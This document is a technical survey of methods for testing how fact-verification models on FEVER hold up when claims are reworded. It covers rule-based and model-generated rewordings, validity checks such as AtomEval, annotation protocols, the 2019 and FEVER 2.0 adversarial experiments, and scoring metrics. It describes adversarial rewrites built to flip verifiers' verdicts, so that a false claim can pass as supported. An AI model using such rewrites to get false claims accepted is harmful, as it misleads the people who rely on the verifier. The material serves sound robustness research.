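| Method | Correct | Typical faults |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified FEVER claims | 97.0% | Mistakes already in the dataset |
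| Hand-written rules | 89.5% | Pattern matches a sentence its author did not foresee |
| SEARs, from all development claims | 62.5% | "a" changed to "the"; "only" deleted |
| SEARs, from a sample of 1,000 claims | 55.0% | The same |
| SEARs, from film reviews | 50.0% | The same, with more changes to quantifiers and determiners |
| WordNet and back-translation | 34.0% | Wrong sense of a word; bad grammar; names replaced by pronouns |

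With samples of this size, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points for the rules and 9 to 10 for the less reliable methods. The rules are clearly better than SEARs, and SEARs are clearly better than WordNet, but the differences among the three sets of SEARs could be due to chance. These rates also include negated claims that the rules produced, so 89.5% is not the share of entailment-preserving rewordings that kept their meaning.

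Several of the faults have logical explanations. The rule for "X is a Y" turned "Chinatown's producer is a Gemini" into "There is a Gemini called Chinatown's producer" because it assumes that X is a name, but "Chinatown's producer" is a description. Changing "a" to "the" can turn "Bullitt is a film directed by Peter Yates" into a claim that he directed only one film. Deleting "only" weakens a claim, so a false claim can become true while keeping its REFUTED label.

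Errors made by rules are easier to fix because they recur. Thorne and Vlachos had earlier inspected 300 claims made by their rules and accepted 270. They rejected 21 of the other 30 because a template used "it" for people. Another 8 came from sentences too complex for the rules, and one came from an original claim that was already ungrammatical. Correcting the pronoun would have raised the acceptance rate to 97%, the same as for unmodified claims. But they judged the claims mainly on grammar, so they could easily have missed a shift in meaning like the one in the *Crash* example.

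Claims written by people are not always better than claims generated by rules. The organisers of the 2019 FEVER 2.0 competition annotated every claim the teams submitted. Thorne and colleagues report that 82.3% of the claims generated by a version of the rules were correct, compared with 64.7% for a team that wrote most of its claims by hand. That team's attempts included vague and hedged statements, and some of its attack types broke the guidelines. The team was trying to fool verifiers, so its figure does not measure how well people do when asked only to reword a claim.

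Even a fairly high correctness rate can distort a flip rate. Suppose a verifier flips on 5% of correct rewordings and changes its verdict on half of the faulty ones, often rightly. If 89.5% of the rewordings are correct, the measured flip rate is

0.895 × 5% + 0.105 × 50% ≈ 9.7%,

and more than half of the flips come from faulty rewordings. If 34% are correct, the measured rate is about 35%. Thorne and colleagues allow for faults by including the correctness rate in their potency score, but an average correction cannot tell which flips were the verifier's mistakes. It is better to remove faulty rewordings before counting.

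### Similarity and entailment checks

Reading every rewording takes a lot of work, so testers often filter them automatically first. The filter that needs the least computation measures sentence similarity. A model converts the original claim and the rewording into vectors, and the filter keeps the rewording if the angle between them is small enough. But two sentences can be very similar by this measure and still differ in the one detail that matters, such as a year.

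In *AtomEval*, Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that a similarity filter can accept many rewrites that change a claim's meaning. They had language models rewrite false FEVER claims in several ways and counted how often a verifier stopped answering REFUTED. When they instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to remove or weaken details, its rewrites changed the verdict of a verifier based on Google's Gemma-7B on 154 of 375 claims. Of those 154 rewrites, 151 passed a similarity filter with a threshold of 0.65, but only 8 passed a check of whether the rewrite still made the original false claim.

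Another option is to ask a language model whether two sentences mean the same thing, but the answer depends on the model's criterion for sameness. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), on models that screen text for safety, uses a small Qwen model as the judge. The validation data were 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5, which is a looser standard than equivalence. Its examples of paraphrases include "I cannot assist with that" and "Let's move on to another topic". These may call for the same safety rating, but only the first is a statement that can be true or false.

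Stricter pipelines do better. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) combines language-model judges with an entailment filter, and people agreed with the results over 92% of the time on all four sets of questions. A stricter version keeps a paraphrase only if every judge accepts it. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports 96.9% to 98.0% agreement between people and its pipeline on 1,072 pairs. The two papers list the same number of pairs for each of three datasets, so they may well be reporting on the same annotations. Even if only 3% of pairs are faulty, they could account for much of a 5% flip rate.

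An entailment check suits a claim test better. An NLI model takes the original claim as the premise and the rewording as the hypothesis, then swaps them. If each entails the other, they are equivalent. If the entailment holds in only one direction, the rewording is weaker or stronger than the original, and the tester knows which labels to recheck.

Using an NLI model to check rewordings becomes circular if it resembles the verifier, which is itself usually an NLI model. If both were trained on FEVER and both handle "There exists a ... called ..." badly, the checker will reject many sound rewordings of this form, including those that would have changed the verifier's verdict. The measured flip rate will then be too low. Using a checker with different training data reduces this risk. Testers should also read a sample of the pairs that the checker rejects, as well as those it accepts.

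An entailment model is also unlikely to catch the *Crash* problem, because it will normally treat two sentences that mention "Crash" as being about the same film.

### AtomEval

AtomEval breaks a claim into small statements, or atoms, and checks whether the rewrite preserves each one. An atom has a subject, a relation, an object and a set of modifiers, which include dates, places, quantities, negation and words such as "only". "Reign Over Me is an American film made in 2010" could become the subject "Reign Over Me", the relation "is", the object "film", and the modifiers "American" and "made in 2010". A fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model extracts the atoms. An NLI model then tests whether the rewrite entails each atom of the original, and explicit rules check dates, quantities and words such as "only".

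For a claim c and a rewrite c′, let Pres(a, c′) be 1 if atom a survives and 0 if it does not. The validity score is

H(c, c′) = ∏ over all atoms a of c of Pres(a, c′),

so it is 1 only if every atom survives. Cen and colleagues use it to correct the attack success rate. Take N refuted claims that the verifier V originally got right, each with evidence eᵢ. The raw success rate is the share on which V no longer answers REFUTED after the rewrite. The validity-aware rate counts only the rewrites that also pass the check:

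VASR = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[V(c′ᵢ, eᵢ) ≠ REFUTED] · H(cᵢ, c′ᵢ),

where 1[...] is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

The experiment used 400 refuted FEVER claims, two rewriting models and five strategies, which gave 4,000 rewrites. Both verifiers were fine-tuned on FEVER. These are three of the results:

| Rewriter and strategy | Verifier | Raw success | Validity-aware success |
|---|---|---|---|
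| GPT-4.1, colloquial wording | Gemma-7B | 17.07% | 2.40% |
| GPT-4.1, colloquial wording | BERT | 12.69% | 10.27% |
| Mistral-7B, details removed or weakened | Gemma-7B | 78.40% | 0.27% |

The largest change, in the last row, is also the least surprising, because the rewriter was told to weaken the claim. The colloquial rewrites are closer to ordinary rewording, and for them the check reverses the comparison between verifiers. Gemma-7B looks less stable than BERT in the raw figures but much more stable once the invalid rewrites are removed, because most of its verdict changes followed a change of meaning. The percentages refer to slightly different sets of claims, 375 for Gemma-7B and 331 for BERT, but that is unlikely to explain so large a reversal.

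Many of the invalid rewrites had changed the claim's meaning to bring it closer to the evidence, which the rewriting models could see. One turned the false claim "Danger UXB is a desk" into "Danger UXB is a television series", which is true. Cen and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 repair 40 invalid rewrites that had changed a verifier's verdict, 20 for each verifier. All 40 then passed the validity check, but only 9 still changed the verdict, 7 with BERT and 2 with Gemma-7B.

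The check is still far from a substitute for human judgement. On 400 pairs labelled by two experts, its results matched their labels 87.5% of the time. Its precision was 80.95%, so about 40 of the 210 rewrites it accepted were invalid. A version without atoms, which compared the claim and rewrite directly, had a much lower precision of 60.43%.

The fine-tuned extractor was right on 376 of 400 test sentences (94%), compared with 260 for GPT-4.1 and 203 for an untuned Llama-3-8B, both prompted. Its advantage is probably smaller than these scores suggest. The training and test sentences came from a random split of 2,400 sentences (400 claims and five rewrites of each), so most test sentences had other versions of the same claim in the training data. The extractor had also learned the annotators' conventions for dividing up a sentence.

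FEVER is listed among the training datasets of the NLI model and both verifiers, so the circularity problem applies here too. The check also tests only whether the rewrite entails the original claim, which allows the rewrite to add new facts. That is reasonable for refuted claims, because adding facts to a refuted claim leaves it refuted, but for supported claims a tester would also have to check that the original entails the rewrite.

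Even for refuted claims, some rewrites that pass the check may not keep the meaning. Cen and colleagues' main example of a valid rewrite attributes the false date for *Reign Over Me* to insider reports. Such reports could exist even if the date is wrong, so a verifier that answers NOT ENOUGH INFO may be right. FEVER's guidelines also ban "it is reported that" from claims.

### An annotation protocol

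For the final check, people should read pairs of claims without knowing the generation method or the verifier's verdicts. The question needs care. The annotators for *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* judged whether two questions "ask the exact same thing", so that one could replace the other without changing the desired answer. For claims, a more exact question is:

> Sentence A is about [title of the Wikipedia page]. Could one of these sentences be true while the other is false?

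The answers should be "no", "A could be true and B false", "B could be true and A false", "both of these", and "too vague or ungrammatical to judge". The second and third answers show whether a rewording is weaker or stronger. The last is necessary because even human-written claims can be unclear. FEVER's annotators flagged 6.63% of its claims as vague or ambiguous. The question identifies the subject of sentence A only, because annotators who are told that both sentences are about the 2004 film will probably miss the problem with *Crash*.

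A second annotator should then choose a verdict from only the reworded claim and the evidence. This catches wrong labels and identifies rewordings, like the *Bullitt* restatement, that are not strictly equivalent but keep their label under FEVER's standard. The tester should report grammar, meaning and label separately, since a single correctness rate does not show which of them failed.

For a correctness rate p and a margin of error m, the number of pairs needed is roughly

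n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m².

If about 95% of rewordings are correct, annotators need to check about 200 pairs to estimate that rate to within 3 percentage points. Each type of rewording needs its own sample, because the overall average can be high even when one template is bad. If annotators find no faults in n pairs, the true fault rate could be as high as about 3/n, which is 1.5% for 200 pairs.

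Annotators can work more efficiently by checking every pair on which the verdict flipped and only a random sample of the others, mixed together so that they cannot tell which is which. Suppose a verifier flips on 100 of 2,000 pairs, and annotators find that the rewording keeps the meaning in 70 of those 100. They also read 200 of the 1,900 pairs without a flip and find that the rewording keeps the meaning in 190, which suggests about 1,805 such pairs among the 1,900. The corrected flip rate is 70 / (70 + 1,805), or 3.7%, instead of 5%.

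At least two people should answer the first question for each pair, and a third should settle disagreements. Measuring their agreement is awkward when nearly all the answers are "same". The usual statistic, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance from how often each annotator gives each answer. Suppose two annotators both answer "same" on 188 of 200 pairs and "different" on 2, and disagree on 10, with each of them answering "different" on 5 of those. They agree on 95% of pairs, but chance agreement is already 93.2%, so κ is only 0.26. If the pairs had been half "same" and half "different", the same 95% agreement would have given a κ of 0.90.

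An alternative statistic, Gwet's AC1, comes to 0.95 for the first set of answers, even though the annotators mostly disagree about which pairs are faulty. Agreement on the "different" answers alone is twice the number of pairs that both annotators called "different", divided by the total number of "different" answers from both. Here it is 4/14, or 29%. The tester should report this figure with the raw agreement and the underlying counts.

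The tester can check whether annotators recognise a change of meaning by adding pairs with a known change, such as a deleted "only", a different year or an added "the". Kappa is easier to interpret on a mixed set like this. Cen and colleagues' experts reached a kappa of 0.84 on a sample in which slightly under half the rewrites were valid. The tester should leave the added pairs out when calculating the correctness rate.

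## Running the test on a whole system: the FEVER experiments of 2019

Research on rewording in fact verification began with experiments in 2019. In March, Thorne and Vlachos used their rules to test six systems that find their own evidence, and in November Thorne and colleagues repeated the test on other claims. The systems are now outdated, and their error rates are a poor estimate of how often a current verifier would fail. The experiments still show how to run such a test because they measured retrieval and inference separately, which makes it possible to find the stage that fails.

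### The systems and the comparison

Four of the six systems were the top four in the 2018 FEVER competition. The other two were baselines that use TF-IDF, the word-matching search method from the original FEVER baseline. The March and November papers use different names for the same systems. Thorne matches these names in his doctoral thesis, *Evidence-based verification and correction of textual claims* (2022).

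| System | Also called | Place in 2018 | Model that gives the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSMN | UNC | 1st | Variant of ESIM |
| HexaF | UCL, UCLMR | 2nd | ESIM |
| Athene | Enhanced ESIM | 3rd | Variant of ESIM |
| Papelo | Transformer | 4th | OpenAI's 2018 transformer |
| TF-IDF + ESIM | | Baseline | ESIM |
| TF-IDF + DA | | Baseline | Decomposable attention |

ESIM is a neural network that reads the claim and the evidence word by word, in order, and compares the words in the two texts. Decomposable attention (DA) makes a similar comparison but, in its basic form, ignores word order. Papelo's transformer is an early relative of today's language models. OpenAI had pretrained it on books, and the Papelo team then trained it on FEVER.

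For the March test, Thorne and Vlachos applied their rules to 9,999 development claims and left the evidence unchanged. They compared each system's accuracy on the new claims with its accuracy on the 2,708 originals that the rules had matched. This is the right comparison because the matched claims were easier than average for some models. With oracle evidence, DA scored 87.94% on the matched claims and 82.83% on the whole development set. It scored 68.06% on the changed claims, a drop of about 20 points from the matched originals, but only about 15 from the whole set.

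Each original claim seems to count once in the accuracy figure before rewording, while its rewordings count separately in the figure after, so a pattern with six templates has more influence on the second figure than on the first. A repeat of the test could correct this by weighting each original claim by its number of rewordings.

The new claims also have a different mix of labels. Only 15% are labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO, because the negation rules applied only to supported and refuted claims. For their overall figures, Thorne and Vlachos randomly discarded claims from the larger classes until all three classes were the same size. Their separate results for each type of change use all the claims.

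Thorne and Vlachos ran the two baseline inference models a second time with oracle evidence. Claims labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO have no human-selected evidence, so for these they used sentences from the Wikipedia page closest to the claim. In a rewording test, it is safest to choose these sentences once, using the original claim, and reuse them for every rewording, because otherwise the evidence could change along with the wording.

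### Accuracy on reworded claims

The March report gives label accuracy, in percent, separately for the entailment-preserving rules, such as the one that produces existential restatements.

| System | Original | Reworded | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM with oracle evidence | 88.27 | 72.11 | −16.16 |
| DA with oracle evidence | 88.69 | 76.80 | −11.89 |
| TF-IDF + ESIM | 52.50 | 43.52 | −8.98 |
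| TF-IDF + DA | 52.42 | 43.89 | −8.53 |
| NSMN | 71.91 | 51.19 | −20.72 |
| HexaF | 78.24 | 56.75 | −21.49 |
| Athene | 68.60 | 40.32 | −28.28 |
| Papelo | 74.00 | 58.61 | −15.39 |

These are large losses for sentences that a human reader would judge the same way as the originals. Neither paper counted flips, but, apart from the weighting problem, NSMN's 20.72-point drop in accuracy means that it changed its verdict on at least 20.72% of the pairs. The true flip rate was probably higher, because flips that cancel out and changes from one wrong verdict to another don't affect accuracy.

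The two TF-IDF baselines lost the fewest points, mainly because they started with fewer right answers. ESIM's accuracy fell by 18% of its starting value with oracle evidence and by 17% with TF-IDF search, so the poor search reduced the number of points lost without making the inference model any more stable.

Both papers' headline figures combine these rewordings with negated claims, on which most systems did worse. With oracle evidence, DA lost 19.88 points in the headline figure but only 11.89 on the rewordings alone. It lost 32.06 points on simple negations and 39.65 on complex ones. The headline drops for DA and ESIM are also similar, at about 20 points each, even though DA was more stable than ESIM on the rewordings alone.

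The November paper gives accuracy only for the mixture. On the test claims, HexaF's accuracy fell from 74.67% to 51.35% and Athene's from 67.56% to 36.84%, close to their headline drops in March. This confirms that the result did not depend on one set of claims, but it cannot show how much of the loss came from rewording.

### Finding the stage that fails

The drops of 16 points for ESIM and 12 for DA with oracle evidence must come from inference. Thorne and Vlachos did not run the four competition systems with oracle evidence, so the best available clue to the source of their losses is how much their retrieval changed. The next table gives recall, the share of the annotated evidence sentences that a system returned, alongside the loss of accuracy. Both figures include negated claims, so the accuracy losses differ from those in the previous table.

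| System | Recall, original | Recall, changed | Change in recall | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF + ESIM | 39.07 | 35.30 | −3.77 | −11.41 |
| NSMN | 75.63 | 69.74 | −5.89 | −22.05 |
| HexaF | 84.86 | 79.62 | −5.24 | −23.19 |
| Athene | 88.94 | 86.66 | −2.28 | −29.16 |
| Papelo | 68.72 | 48.49 | −20.23 | −19.02 |

The rules hardly affected keyword search because rewordings such as "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni called Bullitt" keep the names in the original claim and add only words so common that TF-IDF gives them almost no weight. Athene is the clearest case of an inference failure because it still found nearly all the evidence it had found before but lost 29 points of accuracy.

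Recall is an imperfect guide, though, because a search can return the right sentence along with new distracting ones. HexaF's precision, the share of returned sentences that were annotated evidence, fell from 38.45% to 31.50%. A more direct test, which neither paper includes, is to swap the evidence. Giving the inference model the reworded claim with the sentences retrieved for the original shows whether inference causes a flip, and giving it the original claim with the sentences retrieved for the rewording shows whether retrieval does.

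Papelo's loss of 20 points of recall looks like a retrieval failure, but the way the system works suggests otherwise. Malon (2019), in *Team Papelo*, describes the steps:

1. The system collects Wikipedia articles and keeps up to the first 50 sentences of each, about 128 sentences per claim on average.
2. The transformer judges each sentence separately, with the page title in front of it, as supporting the claim, refuting it or neither.
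3. If any sentence supports the claim, the verdict is SUPPORTED. If none supports it but at least one refutes it, the verdict is REFUTED. If all are neutral, the verdict is NOT ENOUGH INFO.
4. The system returns only the sentences whose judgement matches the verdict.

The inference model therefore also selects the evidence. If a rewording leads the transformer to judge the key sentence neutral, the system drops that sentence from its output, which lowers recall even though the search had found it. Precision stayed above 95%, as one would expect if the model was still right about the few sentences it accepted. Someone who looked only at the recall figures might try to improve Papelo's search, which was probably working well.

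Later results from Thorne support this reading. He tested sentence selectors that judge whether a sentence is relevant to the claim, not whether it supports or refutes it. One based on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, lost about 3 points of recall on rule-generated claims, while Papelo lost 21 in the same experiment. So a trained selector is not necessarily fragile, and Papelo's larger loss seems to come from using the verdict to filter sentences.

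Both 2019 papers state in their text that Papelo's recall fell by 23.17 points, but their tables show losses of 20.23 and 21.47 points. The tables are more reliable, though the subtractions are worth redoing. The March report gives a headline drop of 19.16 points for ESIM with oracle evidence, but the two accuracies beside it differ by 20.06 points.

### Default verdicts

Thorne and Vlachos also examined the systems' wrong answers. Athene labeled most of the changed claims SUPPORTED, while Papelo labeled most of them NOT ENOUGH INFO. Each system in effect defaulted to one verdict for sentences it handled badly.

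Papelo's default helps its FEVER score, because a prediction of NOT ENOUGH INFO, unlike one of SUPPORTED, can earn credit without evidence. After the changes, Papelo's accuracy on the balanced March claims was 55.73%. If it classified every NOT ENOUGH INFO claim correctly, it classified only about a third of the others correctly.

The negated claims help show which label a system defaults to, since NOT ENOUGH INFO is never correct for them. On complex negations, Papelo's accuracy fell from 69.27% to 30.02%. Athene was the only system that lost less accuracy on negations than on rewordings, dropping 14.57 points on simple negations and 28.28 on rewordings. A system that always answers SUPPORTED is right whenever a negation turns a false claim into a true one, so Athene's smaller drop isn't necessarily evidence of skill with negation.

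Papelo still labeled many supported claims correctly, and its default answer of NOT ENOUGH INFO may have been correct for some refuted ones, because evidence that refutes a claim does not strictly refute its existential restatement. These answers are unlikely to reflect logical inference, because Papelo's score also fell 26 points on simple negations, where the same argument does not apply.

A tester can catch all of this by counting, for each correct label, how often the verifier gives each verdict before and after rewording. The direction of the drift also matters. With a system like Athene, someone could get a false claim marked SUPPORTED by rewording it, while a system like Papelo would more often fail to reach a verdict.

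### Could faulty rewordings explain the drops?

Thorne and Vlachos had rejected 30 of the 300 generated claims they checked. If a tenth of all the rewordings are faulty, the faulty ones can lower accuracy by at most 10 points, and only if the system is right on all of their originals and wrong on all of the faulty versions. NSMN, HexaF and Athene each lost more than 20 points.

For the other models, the answer is less certain. The 300 claims included negations, and only about 60% of the submission they came from was entailment-preserving. In the worst case, if all 30 faults were in that part, the fault rate there would be about 17%. Among the rule-generated claims in FEVER 2.0, the rate was nearly 18%. Faults at that rate could in principle account for the whole drop for Papelo and both models with oracle evidence.

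I would be surprised if they did.

Of the 30 faults, 21 were the word "it" used for a person. This grammatical error doesn't change the label, so a verifier that changes its verdict because of the error is still wrong. The other nine faults affect at most 5% of the entailment-preserving claims.

In the November results, only half of the claims from the film-review SEARs were correct, yet Athene's FEVER score on them was 62.26%, about the same as its 61.32% in the 2018 competition. NSMN and HexaF also scored as well as they had in the competition. Athene scored 31.53% on claims from the hand-written rules, which were correct far more often. Faulty claims evidently do not lower a score by much unless they are also unlike the claims the system was trained on.

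Thorne later repeated the test with 103 rules, including templates that use "they" for people. Annotators accepted 91.8% of the entailment-preserving claims, compared with 91.2% of unmodified ones, so rewording had added no detectable faults. The four competition systems still scored roughly 9 to 16 points lower on these rewordings than on the original claims to which all the rules were applied. In March, their FEVER scores had dropped by 15 to 29 points. Cleaner templates may partly explain the smaller drops, but the mix of rules and labels also changed. Rewording does lower scores, but the size of the drop depends heavily on which rewordings the tester chooses.

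### Why the verdicts changed

Part of the drop may come from some systems having been trained on the original claims. Thorne and Vlachos note that the released version of HexaF was trained on development data, which would raise its accuracy on the original claims and exaggerate the drop from rewording. The same may be true of Papelo. Malon reports a FEVER score of 58.44% on the competition's development set, but Thorne and Vlachos measured 72.99% for the released system on half of those claims. NSMN and Athene scored within about 2 points of their competition results on the development claims, so training on those claims does not explain their losses.

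Thorne and Vlachos based their rules on the hypothesis that the systems had learned the sentence patterns of the training data. The word pair "is a", for example, occurs 14,254 times in the training claims that Thorne counted. The comparison with the film-review SEARs fits this hypothesis. The hand-written rules, which change the sentence pattern, did a lot of harm, while replacing "movie" with "film", which keeps the pattern, did little.

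Results for later models suggest the same thing. With oracle evidence and Thorne's larger set of rules, ESIM lost 27.7 points, BERT 23.4 and RoBERTa 19.6. RoBERTa has the same basic architecture as BERT but was pretrained on more data, which included more ways of phrasing things. This evidence is only suggestive, because the figures include negations and the two models' pretraining differed in other ways.

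Thorne and Vlachos also suspected that the models relied on shared words. This explains the negation results well, because adding "not" barely changes the overlap. It explains the rewording results poorly, because the rewordings also keep most of the shared words. A verifier that only counted shared words would have been fairly stable on them, as keyword search was. DA, which compares words without regard to order, lost less than ESIM on rewordings and more on complex negations, as expected of a model that relies on word overlap.

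A verifier may also base part of its verdict on the claim alone. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on FEVER claims without any evidence. It reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer. The annotators' habits had left clues in the wording. For example, about 83% of the training claims containing "did not" were refuted.

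Schuster and colleagues tested whether full verifiers used such clues by writing new claims and evidence so that each claim appeared once with evidence that supported it and once with evidence that refuted it. A model therefore could not predict the label from the wording of the claim alone. NSMN's accuracy was 81.8% on ordinary supported and refuted claims, but 58.7% on the new pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

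If the wording of a claim influences the verdict directly, rewording it can change the verdict even when the model handles the evidence in the same way. Nobody checked whether this happened with the 2019 rewordings. A tester could train a model on the claims alone and run it on both versions of each claim. If its predictions change on the same pairs as the full verifier's, clues in the wording are a likely cause. The problem also affects models newer than the 2018 systems. In Thorne's thesis, RoBERTa reached 61.5% on FEVER from the claim alone, and 79.1% when he left out the claims labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO.

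### What FEVER 2.0 added

The March rules served as a baseline for FEVER 2.0, a competition in three phases. Teams first built verification systems, then wrote claims to break them, and finally tried to repair them. During the second phase, a team could submit samples of 50 claims twice a day and see how eight systems scored on them.

Most of the claims were both harder than FEVER's and worded differently. Some required comparing the areas of several regions or combining facts about several people, so a wrong verdict on them reveals little about rewording. Nine claims from the team TMLab come closer to testing rewording alone. TMLab wrote them by rewording sentences from Wikipedia with vocabulary from unrelated texts. Thorne and colleagues report that the eight systems gave the right label to 43% of these claims on average, but none returned the right evidence with it, so every FEVER score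 was zero. Although the sample is small, it shows the limits of the March finding about retrieval. Keyword search is stable when a rewording keeps the keywords but can fail completely when it replaces them.

*DeSePtion* (Hidey, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2020) describes another team's claims and the only repaired system in the competition. For one group of claims, the team replaced words with synonyms or with broader or narrower terms, choosing replacements that fooled a trained model and then checking the labels by hand. Their new system found more of the evidence for these claims than their earlier one, raising recall from 65.71% to 75.71%. But its accuracy fell from 33.33% to 29.76%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Better retrieval did not help because the inference model still failed on the replaced words.

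Hidey and colleagues had more success with dates. In some claims they replaced "in 2001" with "4 years before 2005", which has the same truth conditions but requires arithmetic. In others they used a wider range of years, which makes the claim weaker. They added a step that extracts the dates and compares them by fixed rules, and accuracy on the date claims rose from 30.99% to 53.52%.

Newer inference models were also less accurate on the FEVER 2.0 claims. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021) reports results for ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT. After training on FEVER, the base version scored 95.07% on ordinary FEVER claims with all three labels and 62.01% on the supported and refuted claims from FEVER 2.0. A larger version scored 96.47% and 72.58%. Because the models were given the evidence and didn't have to search for it, these gaps come from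 inference, but they combine the effects of unfamiliar wording, harder reasoning and a different mix of labels.

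## Scoring the test and comparing models

A rewording test produces at least two verdicts for every claim, and the same verdicts can yield very different scores. In an invented example, a verifier that can answer only SUPPORTED or REFUTED judges 1,000 claims and one rewording of each. It is right on 800 of the originals. After rewording, 70 verdicts go from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right.

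| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | 800/1,000 − 760/1,000 | 4 points |
| Flip rate | (70 + 30)/1,000 | 10% |
| Error among originally correct claims | 70/800 | 8.75% |
| Recovery among originally wrong claims | 30/200 | 15% |
| Right on both wordings | 730/1,000 | 73% |
| Right on at least one wording | 830/1,000 | 83% |
| McNemar's statistic | (70 − 30)²/(70 + 30) | 16 |

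The accuracy drop measures only the net change, so flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out, sometimes completely. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, the small model Qwen-3 1.7B had the same accuracy on a set of factual questions whether the researchers graded its answer to the original wording or its most common answer across all wordings. Yet those two answers received different grades on 23.12% of the questions.

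The flip rate does not show whether a flip made the verdict better or worse. It also depends on the label set. Merging REFUTED and NOT ENOUGH INFO removes flips between the two, so rates from different label sets are not comparable.

The error rate among originally correct claims is useful to someone who trusts a verdict and wants to know how easily a rewording would change it. It leaves out the 30 recoveries, so testers should report the recovery rate beside it. It is also hard to compare across models, because each model has its own set of originally correct claims, and a stronger model's set includes harder ones. Comparing models only on claims that both originally got right avoids this problem.

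McNemar's statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), where b and c are the numbers of flips in the two directions. If flips in both directions were equally likely, it would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a value of 16 is strong evidence that accuracy fell. But the test only detects whether flips favor one direction. With 50 flips each way, the statistic is 0 even though the verifier changed its verdict on a tenth of the claims, so reporting "no significant effect of rewording" would be misleading.

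### Potency and resilience

Thorne and colleagues proposed two scores that allow for faulty rewordings, one for methods of generating claims and one for verification systems. The potency of a method a is

Potency(a) = cₐ × (1/|S|) Σ over systems s in S of (1 − f(s, a)),

where cₐ is the method's correctness rate, estimated from a sample that people checked, and f(s, a) is the score of system s on the method's claims, from 0 to 1. For f they used the FEVER score. On claims from the hand-written rules, the six systems had an average FEVER score of 36.84%, so the average error was 63.16%. Multiplying by the correctness rate of 89.5% gives a potency of 56.53%.

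| Method | Average error (raw potency) | Correctness rate | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 63.16% | 89.5% | 56.53% |
| Unmodified FEVER claims | 44.79% | 97.0% | 43.46% |
| SEARs, from all development claims | 57.84% | 62.5% | 36.15% |
| SEARs, from a sample of 1,000 claims | 53.90% | 55.0% | 29.65% |
| SEARs, from film reviews | 47.36% | 50.0% | 23.68% |
| WordNet and back-translation | 65.64% | 34.0% | 22.32% |

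WordNet causes the most errors but ranks last because most of its claims are faulty, which is what the score was designed to show.

Unmodified claims, in the second row, have a potency of 43.46%, so a method that changed nothing would rank above all but one of the real methods. Potency counts every error, including those a system would have made on the original claim, and the two TF-IDF baselines fail on most claims however they are worded. Adding another weak system to the test would raise the potency of nearly every method. A better score would subtract the error rate on the same claims before the change. Subtracting the 44.79% for unmodified claims gives a rough estimate of 18.4 points for the rules and 2.6 for the film-review SEARs.

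Multiplying by cₐ is also only an approximation. A tester wants the share of claims that are correct and still receive a wrong verdict, and the product equals that share only if systems fail equally often on correct and faulty claims. This hardly matters for the rules, because only 10.5% of their claims are faulty, so the true figure must lie between 52.7% and 63.2%. For WordNet, 65.64% of the claims are faulty, and the true figure could be anything from 0, if all the wrong verdicts fall on faulty claims, to 34%, if every correct claim receives a wrong verdict.

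The resilience of a system s is its average score over the set A of generation methods, weighted by correctness rate:

Resilience(s) = Σ over a in A of cₐ × f(s, a) / Σ over a in A of cₐ.

Unmodified claims do not enter into it. Papelo, which the paper lists as "Transformer", had FEVER scores of 56.36% on the rules, 58.26%, 62.66% and 68.67% on the three sets of SEARs, and 44.24% on WordNet. Its resilience is therefore

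(0.895 × 56.36 + 0.625 × 58.26 + 0.55 × 62.66 + 0.50 × 68.67 + 0.34 × 44.24) / (0.895 + 0.625 + 0.55 + 0.50 + 0.34) = 170.69 / 2.91 = 58.66%.

The last column of the next table shows each system's FEVER score on the rule-generated claims divided by its score on the originals of those claims. This ratio is not from the paper.

| System | FEVER score in the 2018 competition or baseline | Resilience | Share of score kept under the rules |
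|---|---|---|---|
| Papelo | 57.04% | 58.66% | 76% |
| NSMN | 63.98% | 51.09% | 71% |
| HexaF | 62.34% | 50.06% | 67% |
| Athene | 61.32% | 43.98% | 50% |
| TF-IDF + ESIM | 36.87% | 26.86% | 63% |
| TF-IDF + DA | 27.71% | 22.28% | 66% |

Papelo, fourth on FEVER, ranked first for resilience, and NSMN, first on FEVER, ranked second. The other systems kept their order, so Thorne and colleagues conclude that resilience generally goes with performance on the original task. The formula accounts for some of that agreement, because resilience includes ordinary accuracy. A system that is right on 60% of claims and never changes a verdict has a resilience of 60%, which is lower than that of a system whose accuracy falls from 90% to 65%. Athene lost half its score under the rules, a larger share than either baseline lost, yet its resilience is far above theirs.

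Resilience also reflects how well a system handles negation, not only rewording. Of the 61 rules, 42 negate the claim, so a system can lose resilience by missing a "not". The three sets of SEARs carry 58% of the weight, although they come from one method and one of them barely lowered the top systems' scores. Papelo's lead may also come partly from its default verdict, NOT ENOUGH INFO, and from possible training on the original claims. Memorising those claims would help most on SEARs, which change only a word or two.

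### Families of rewordings

When a claim has several rewordings, a tester can score the original and all its rewordings together as a family. Family consistency is the share of families in which every verdict is right. *CONDAQA* (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022) used a score of this type for questions about passages that contain a negation. Crowdworkers made three edited versions of each passage: one reworded the negated statement, one changed what the negation applied to, and one removed the negation. The best model answered 73.26% of all questions correctly, but it was right on all four versions of the passage for only 42.18% of questions.

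That gap is a poor measure of sensitivity to rewording. When the family contained only the original passage and its reworded version, the same model's consistency was 72.80%. Most of the loss came from edits that can change the answer, so a claim test should score entailment-preserving and entailment-altering changes separately. Over the four versions, people also scored lower on consistency (81.58%) than on accuracy (91.94%).

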